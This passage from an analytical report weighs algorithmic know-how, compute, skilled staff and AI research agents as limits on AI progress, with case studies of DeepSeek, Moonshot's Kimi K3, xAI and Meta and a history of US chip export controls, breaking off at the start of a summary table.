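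The same four-month interval understates OpenAI's lead, because it starts when customers could first see the method's effects, and the company had the method before it had a product. A method that only makes training cheaper may have no effects that customers can see, and could stay secret much longer. Outsiders can also time only the secrets that have come out, which biases the sample.

Companies behave as if the remaining secrets are valuable. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid material that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki likewise hesitated before publishing OpenAI's loss figures,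 because they would show competitors where the company stood. Companies may overrate their secrets, but they know what those secrets are, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

Both sides are probably right about different kinds of knowledge. A big idea with a visible result spreads within months. Many small improvements, each worth perhaps 1.2-fold, spread more slowly because no single announcement alerts rivals to them, and rivals must discover each one or hire people who know it. These improvements could well explain a leader's advantage over a company with the same chips.

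### What a few months of knowledge are worth in chips

Every gain in training efficiency is a piece of knowledge, so a developer who learns of it late needs more compute to produce an equally good model. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer who is *m* months behind on methods needs *g*^(*m*/12) times as much compute.

| Delay in learning new methods | Extra compute needed at *g* = 3 | At *g* = 6 | At *g* = 16 |
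|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times | 16 times |

At *g* = 6, a company using year-old methods would pay about $840 million to match a rival's $140 million run. Faster progress makes current knowledge more valuable and reduces the compute that anyone with that knowledge needs to reach a given capability. By this arithmetic, a government gains as much from keeping its own methods secret for a year as from cutting a rival's chips to a sixth. If reasoning models are typical, though, a year of secrecy is much harder to achieve.

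Scale-dependence gives less protection against small developers than it seems to. In the mixture-of-experts example, a group with 10^24 operations gets a 3.1-fold saving, while a developer with 10^25 gets a 4-fold saving. At *g* = 6, that difference delays the group by less than two months. A group with eight chips and 10^22 operations is delayed by about five months. Several such methods combined would lengthen both delays, and reinforcement learning might not work at all below some size.

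Whether to limit compute or knowledge depends partly on these figures. Forethought argues that if most past gains needed growing compute, a firm cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than people have assumed, with less need to restrict research. Withholding methods while compute keeps growing would work badly, because good ideas become obvious at larger scale. Even a clumsy Transformer, built today by someone who had never seen one, would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold.

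A plan that publishes methods and relies on monitoring compute has the opposite weakness. backslashN describes one such proposal, Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If clusters too small to monitor could also use the advances, publication would give a small developer the one input it couldn't buy.

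## Skilled staff and their replacement by AI agents

A published method is useful only to people who can make it work. Developers have usually had to hire or train such people, which is slow. AI agents now do a growing share of this work, so a developer short of researchers can pay for agents to do some of it. How much this weakens the staff barrier depends on which parts of the job agents can do, and on how much of the research depends on chips rather than people.

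### What staff know that papers leave out

Choosing experiments is the hardest skill to write down. If a team has 50 ideas and enough chips to test ten properly, researchers who pick a useful idea one time in five will get two improvements on average, twice as many as researchers who manage one in ten. Judgement also includes knowing how far to trust a small test. A team that can rely on runs a thousandth of full size can try a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size run, but some useful methods look worthless at that scale. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this problem. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job as finding out "how to turn compute into smarter models", and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* explains that the team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its chips.

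Engineers then have to keep the large run going. In a run of 10^26 operations, each wasted day would cost about $1.2 million at the chip prices used earlier. If the loss suddenly jumps, they have to work out whether the cause is a faulty chip, a bad batch of text or a setting that worked well in smaller runs. People learn this mostly by doing it, and few organisations carry out runs of that size.

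There is little public evidence on how many people it takes to develop a leading model. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, but turning such ideas into a leading model takes far more, much as Britain needed about a thousand people to build a bomb whose design it already understood. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) had to measure staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek by total headcounts from PitchBook, a business database. These include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Employers and governments evidently think the skill is concentrated in a few people, since Meta made very large pay offers to its rivals' researchers in 2025 and China restricts its engineers' travel. Neither fact shows how much slower a developer would be without those people.

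### People or compute for experiments

Researchers come up with ideas, and chips test them. Economists describe how two such inputs combine with a production function, and the standard choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*F* = [*γ* · *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*) · *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* the compute for experiments, *L* the research labour and *γ* the weight on compute. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input replaces the other. The formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas function, *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1−*γ*), when *σ* = 1. Labour and compute are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The bakery's bakers and ovens were perfect complements, with *σ* = 0.

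The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows and compute does not, with equal weight on each.

| Elasticity *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

At *σ* = 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort, because every new idea would have to wait for chips. At *σ* = 2.58 there is no such limit, and a developer with many skilled staff could make up for a shortage of chips.

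Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how the four companies divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If the price of compute falls relative to wages, a firm that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. Their baseline model fits

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the firms bought far more of it per employee, and *σ* came out at 2.58.

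The alternative model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages still fell as a share of spending. Firms apparently could not use staff in place of experiments. The model's estimate of *σ* was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make people and large experiments perfect complements.

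Neither result deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should also leave *σ* unchanged, but *σ* falls from 2.58 to about zero.

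Their work matters for automated research because *σ* helps to decide whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. They write the growth of algorithm quality *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^*φ* · *F*^*λ*

where *θ* is a constant, *φ* measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. If *σ* is above 1, progress explodes whenever *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, which some economists think possible. If *σ* is below 1, it explodes only if *φ* alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion without any help from AI.

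How far a skilled team can make up for having few chips probably varies with the kind of research. An eight-chip machine would have been enough to discover about half of the published innovations Barnett listed, and a clever team can do a lot of that kind of work with few chips. Cleverness helps much less with methods that show their value only in very large runs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes a middle case, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Other analysts have adopted his formula, though the exponents are an informed guess.

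### How much research agents now do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports the company's own measurements. The main figures are the shares of delegated tasks that agents finished without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Length of task for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
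| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did best at checking on training runs, which used to require experience with large runs. They succeeded in 79 per cent of these tasks but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for serving models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Spotting a problem is easier than repairing it, so the 79 per cent doesn't mean that agents could run a large cluster by themselves.

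These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the kinds of tasks they delegated changed over the period. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people learning what to hand over. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

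METR measures the same trend with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit METR's tasks could measure at the time. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of these tasks are in software and have checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of whether a model would choose the right research project for the next month.

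Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate compute. By its index, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index.

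Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what this implies for research output. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. The estimate barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes, because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

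The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for similar tasks. Kwa calculates that a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, would cut the gain to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they would not have bothered to write before.

Staff surveys give higher figures but are worse evidence. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every employee worked four times as fast. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Such self-reports also proved misleading in METR's early-2025 trial, where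 programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, though the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

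METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for anyone asking which input is limiting, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning.

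The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a threshold. Its public report in August described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

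If AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up much more than twofold, since labour is only one input. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling progress on a fixed amount of experiment compute takes 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5 times the labour. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates about ten times. Overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra goes above that range because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which would fit, but this has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

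Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption of fixed compute. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that the added experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confident statement doesn't resolve this, because it is about training compute, which is allocated separately from experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, experiment compute would have needed to grow only about 2.2-fold beyond its old trend to explain half of a doubling.

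Tadepalli's objection is strong, but dividing the credit between agents and compute is partly arbitrary. If agents gave Anthropic a reason to buy the extra chips, the two inputs rose together and neither would have had as much effect alone. For someone deciding what to restrict, it matters more that compute plays a large role in both explanations.

### When chips buy labour

Agents run on chips, so a developer that uses them can turn inference compute into research labour. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

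*L* = *H* + *A* · *K*_inf / *c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*_inf is the inference compute and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms, a higher *A*, let the same chips run more of them. The formula assumes an AI that can fully replace a researcher, which today's agents can't do, but it gives a sense of where things are heading.

Suppose two companies have equally good staff, but one has a tenth of the other's chips. While people do all the work, the smaller company's research effort is 0.1^0.45, or 35 per cent, of its rival's. Once agents do all the work, its labour also falls to a tenth of its rival's, and so does its research effort. Automation therefore increases the rival's lead from about 2.8 times to ten times. Compute gaps this large are common. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax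 and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies have made up for some of their shortage of compute with talented staff, but that advantage will shrink if their rivals can run thousands of equally able agents.

OpenAI is already buying labour in this way. Its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This figure measures activity, as Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) pointed out about an earlier version. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds something.

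So far, AI agents have only partly turned the need for skilled staff into a need for compute. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. That is a large share, but it implies that they wanted to keep the other 60 per cent.

### An outsider with rented agents

A developer outside the leading companies can rent agents or download an open-weight model to run as one, but it can't get the leaders' unreleased models, which are stronger. Mowshowitz notes that adding internal models to the public ones raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more compute than members of the public do.

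On hacking tests, open-weight models trail the best public ones by four to seven months. If the lag is similar for research, an outsider using a downloaded model in October 2026 had agents roughly as capable as OpenAI's in March, which finished 23 per cent of the shorter tasks. At METR's doubling time, a seven-month lag means the outsider's agents can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the best public models can. The gap with OpenAI is wider, since its researchers could use unreleased models.

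Suppose an outside group rents 1,000 chips for a month of experiments, at a cost of $1.4 million, and runs 100 agents throughout. With an open-weight model at the earlier estimate of 97 cents an agent-hour, the agents would cost about $70,000, or 5% of the chip rental. Dividing the median spending by the average running time in OpenAI's figures gives a rate nearer $50 an hour, at which the agents would cost about $3.8 million. The group could therefore run some agents cheaply, but agents as good as OpenAI's may cost more than the experiments.

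The group would also need people to direct the agents. Those 100 agents would put in 300 eight-hour workdays every day, and at OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, they would need about 50 supervisors. Five people could supervise the agents less closely, but more than half of the attempts would fail, and inexperienced people might not notice which ones. The badly managed weapons projects that Hymans describes achieved little despite having able scientists, and bad management can waste agents just as easily. However, OpenAI's ratio has risen elevenfold, so a group may soon need far fewer than 50 people.

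Reproducing published work is the easiest case for an outsider. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Outsiders can thus buy much of the tacit skill once needed to reproduce a paper's results, if its code is public. Without the code, agents must fill the gaps by experiment, which again requires chips.

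An outsider can probably find the chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is outside the leading companies, although those companies' share is rising and could become much larger within a few years.

### What efficiency gains do to the staff barrier

If the cost of inference at a fixed level of ability continues to fall 13-fold a year, the $3.8 million of agent time would cost about $290,000 a year later. Agents would also be able to do longer tasks. At METR's doubling time, their time horizons grow tenfold a year, so a horizon of 27 hours would become about 270 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for work that lasts that long, and agents have been weakest at the judgement needed to plan it.

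Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given test, but frontier companies use the freed compute to train stronger models, and their tests have to scale up to match. Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote that an algorithmic advance multiplies effective research compute and effective training compute equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. As agents take over more of the work, chips for experiments will probably limit a leading developer more than staff will.

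A follower with a fixed target, such as a company or government that wants to match an existing capability, is in a better position. If the training compute for that capability falls sixfold in a year, the same chips allow six times as many full-scale attempts. The follower can then recover from mistakes that a more experienced team would have avoided, which reduces its need for experienced people. Its agents also get cheaper and more capable. A shortage of elite researchers is therefore likely to delay it by months, and by less each year. It will still need some competent engineers to choose the target, notice when the agents have gone wrong and keep the cluster running.

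## AI developers that lacked one input

No AI developer has had to work without any chips or any researchers, so AI has no equivalent of a state without fissile material. But some companies have had much less of one input than their rivals, and others much more. Nuclear research compares states by whether they built a bomb, and the same approach can be used to compare these companies by how many months they trailed the frontier. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did well with relatively few chips, while xAI and Meta had plenty and got mixed results. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, though it has changed its mind several times.

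### DeepSeek

According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million at $2 a chip-hour. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with the first US export controls. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and many people concluded that a skilled team needed very few chips.

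DeepSeek said that its reported $5.6 million training cost covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. R1 is good evidence that a company can match a known capability with a modest final run, but the size of that run is a poor guide to how many chips the company had. Nuclear latency indices were wrong about North Korea for a similar reason, because they relied on a proxy for what the country had.

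DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, which reportedly runs on processors made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Running a model on Huawei's chips is much easier than training it on them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. It also cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so its selection of evidence should be treated with some caution. If those estimates are roughly right, though, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia for the whole Chinese industry.

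How DeepSeek's V4 compares with other models depends on who chose the benchmarks. On those DeepSeek reported, V4 performed about as well as models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) used benchmarks it had committed to in advance and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were roughly twelve times V4's.

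| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unseen by developers) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 78% |

Some of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek training its model with the public tests in mind. But scores on the first two benchmarks are so near the maximum that they would barely distinguish the models even if DeepSeek had never looked at the questions. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA, so a mistake in CAISI's set-up is unlikely. Eight months is the better estimate, although CAISI is part of a government that wants its controls to work.

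The figure measures how long ago the frontier was at V4's level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time DeepSeek would need to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure because it depends on the chips and staff DeepSeek will have.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, took this as the end of the conventional view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months. thezvi disagreed, putting K3 at least four months behind and probably six. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot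 admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leaders.

The gap was much wider in hacking. The British and American testing institutes gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
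|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already do real damage to a small and badly defended company. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off and without the usual customer restrictions, so K3 was compared with stronger versions than the public could use. Their report does not give the gap in months. The fairest estimate seems to be that K3 was four to six months behind on general ability in July 2026, and further behind on the hardest hacking tasks.

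Within a week of K3's release, the White House offered its own explanation for how Moonshot had done so well despite being short of chips. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching the model to avoid detection. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that he published no evidence and that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. China's government denied the charge and called the threat of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models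 gain ground* (2026).

Several experts doubted that distillation could explain Moonshot's Kimi K3. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources Moonshot had put into it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

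The dates also weaken the strongest version of the charge. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out. That was long enough to collect answers for a last round of post-training, but far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have mostly finished pretraining before Fable went on sale. However, Moonshot could have been copying answers from older Claude models for months, as Anthropic alleged in February.

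The claim about chips is easier to believe, even without published evidence. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot wanted more access to chips from the same Nvidia family for a much larger successor. Moonshot also reportedly expects that losing overseas computing power would hurt it badly, so it must be using a good deal of it. It is less clear whether that use was illegal, because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier rule on worldwide chip sales. This raised the question of whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips without the necessary licences (Quartz, 2026).

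Moonshot's K3 succeeded with fewer chips than the leaders had, though nobody outside the company knows how many fewer. Moonshot's president said the company couldn't simply scale up its compute, so it concentrated on efficiency (Gordon, 2026). That explanation fits the case well, and it means that knowledge and staff made up for part of the shortage. The shortage matters again when customers want to use the model. An analyst quoted by Morningstar said that running K3 well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each, which Chinese companies can't legally buy.

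### xAI and Meta

In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came close to testing whether having the most chips is enough to build the best model. It installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days and then doubled the number. In February 2025, about half a year after the first part of the cluster started work, it released Grok 3, which scored higher than any earlier model. This short interval suggests that compute was the last input xAI lacked, since it already had experienced researchers, many of them from Google and OpenAI.

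xAI's lead lasted only a week, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index for about a month that summer before GPT-5 passed it. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and by the end of that year the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A huge cluster evidently got xAI to the frontier faster than any other new company, but did not keep it there. Better methods elsewhere and the loss of senior staff are both possible explanations, but they are hard to separate because the people who left took their knowledge with them.

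Meta had the chips for longer, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users when they came out in April 2025. It spent about $72 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on data centres. Management decided that the company lacked people. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group then made very large offers to rivals' researchers. Meta reorganised it again within months and cut about 600 jobs there in October.

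The result, Muse Wonder, appeared in October 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index's mix of tests changes from time to time, so the 44 can't safely be compared with K3's 57 in July. Meta also released a more powerful version, Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks for the two models. Artificial Analysis hadn't scored the Full version, so the true gap between the companies' best models is probably somewhat smaller.

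Sixteen months after its hiring campaign began, Meta had chips, money and well-known researchers, but its model was still well behind. This resembles the nuclear programmes that had the equipment and failed, and organisation is again the obvious explanation. People who have worked together through several large training runs have skills that a group of new recruits lacks, and reorganising a team breaks up what it has built. But Meta's advertising and recommendation systems also need enormous numbers of chips, and nobody outside the company knows how many its researchers could use. Meta has also been selling cheap models, including Muse Ember, which scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, so it may have been aiming for low prices as much as for the most capable model.

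### What happens when the chips are taken away

The strongest evidence on whether an input limits AI capability comes from removing it. US chip controls restrict access to compute, but they have changed too often to make a clean experiment.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on exporting advanced chips to China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world |
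| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | Sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that chips for Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are |
| November 2026 | New licensing rule covers overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

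Baker McKenzie describes the January 2026 change, and the May guidance comes from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that writes these rules. BIS had to address data centres abroad because Chinese companies had found they could rent chips they weren't allowed to import. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in South-East Asia. Smuggling is another route, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

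The November rule, explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. With the same assumptions about chip performance as before, a cluster that size would complete 10^24 operations in a little over five weeks but would need a year for 10^25. The rule therefore requires a licence for training near the frontier but not for small customers. It counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between them.

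The rule is weaker for chips already abroad. An operator that was serving Chinese companies before November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions", a threat that is much less serious for a company that doesn't want to buy the next generation of chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where they might be diverted.

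The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, gives the clearest account of the effects so far. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

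The waiting-time formula can convert Moonshot's expectation into an estimate of how much the company depends on overseas chips. A six-month delay corresponds to a cut in compute by a factor of *g*^0.5.

| Yearly efficiency gain *g* | Cut in compute that causes a six-month delay | Share of Moonshot's compute that would be overseas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 42% |
| 6 | 2.4-fold | 59% |
| 16 | 4-fold | 75% |

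A simpler assumption, that each major model needs a fixed amount of compute and Moonshot uses all it has, gives 50 per cent. These estimates are all guesses based on another guess, but they all suggest that Moonshot probably rents about half its training compute abroad. Slower releases would also leave it further behind on average. If Moonshot makes no smaller updates between releases, a model that is replaced after six months is on average three months further behind the frontier than at its release, and one that is replaced after a year is six months further behind.

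Moonshot's forecast of slower releases is more believable than most, since the company has been raising money and planning to list its shares in Hong Kong, and predicting slower releases helps with neither. It is still a forecast, whereas Z.ai's delay has already happened. But that delay began before the rule could have had any effect, and one source blamed it partly on American companies getting better at blocking distillation. Z.ai therefore lost some of its access to two inputs within a few months, and it is unknown how much of the delay each loss caused. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model. It claims that a new design makes the model as good as others three or four times the size, which is the kind of substitution that a company short of chips would attempt.

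Prices provide further, but much weaker, evidence. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 later in November, a fall of 7 per cent. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which they probably would not have needed to do if Chinese companies had been a small part of the market. But the small fall in price suggests that the rule will move computing power from one country's companies to another's and leave little of it idle.

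Anthropic argues that closing both loopholes, overseas chips and distillation, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study suggesting that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same formula, an elevenfold shortfall means a delay of 26 months if *g* is 3, 16 months if it is 6 and 10 months if it is 16, which roughly matches Anthropic's range. This match assumes that a national shortage would shrink every company's largest training run in proportion. A government could instead give most of its chips to one or two companies, leaving them with a much smaller shortfall. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's recent training runs were fairly small also weakens the argument. The shortage would probably do more harm to Chinese companies' experiments and their ability to serve customers than to their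 largest training runs.

So far the lag has been shorter than Anthropic's target. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). The controls were in force for that whole period, so the figure can't show what they achieved. Without them, Chinese companies might have caught up completely or might still have been seven months behind.

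### What a handful of cases can establish

| Case | Comparison | Result | Input it points to | Rival explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
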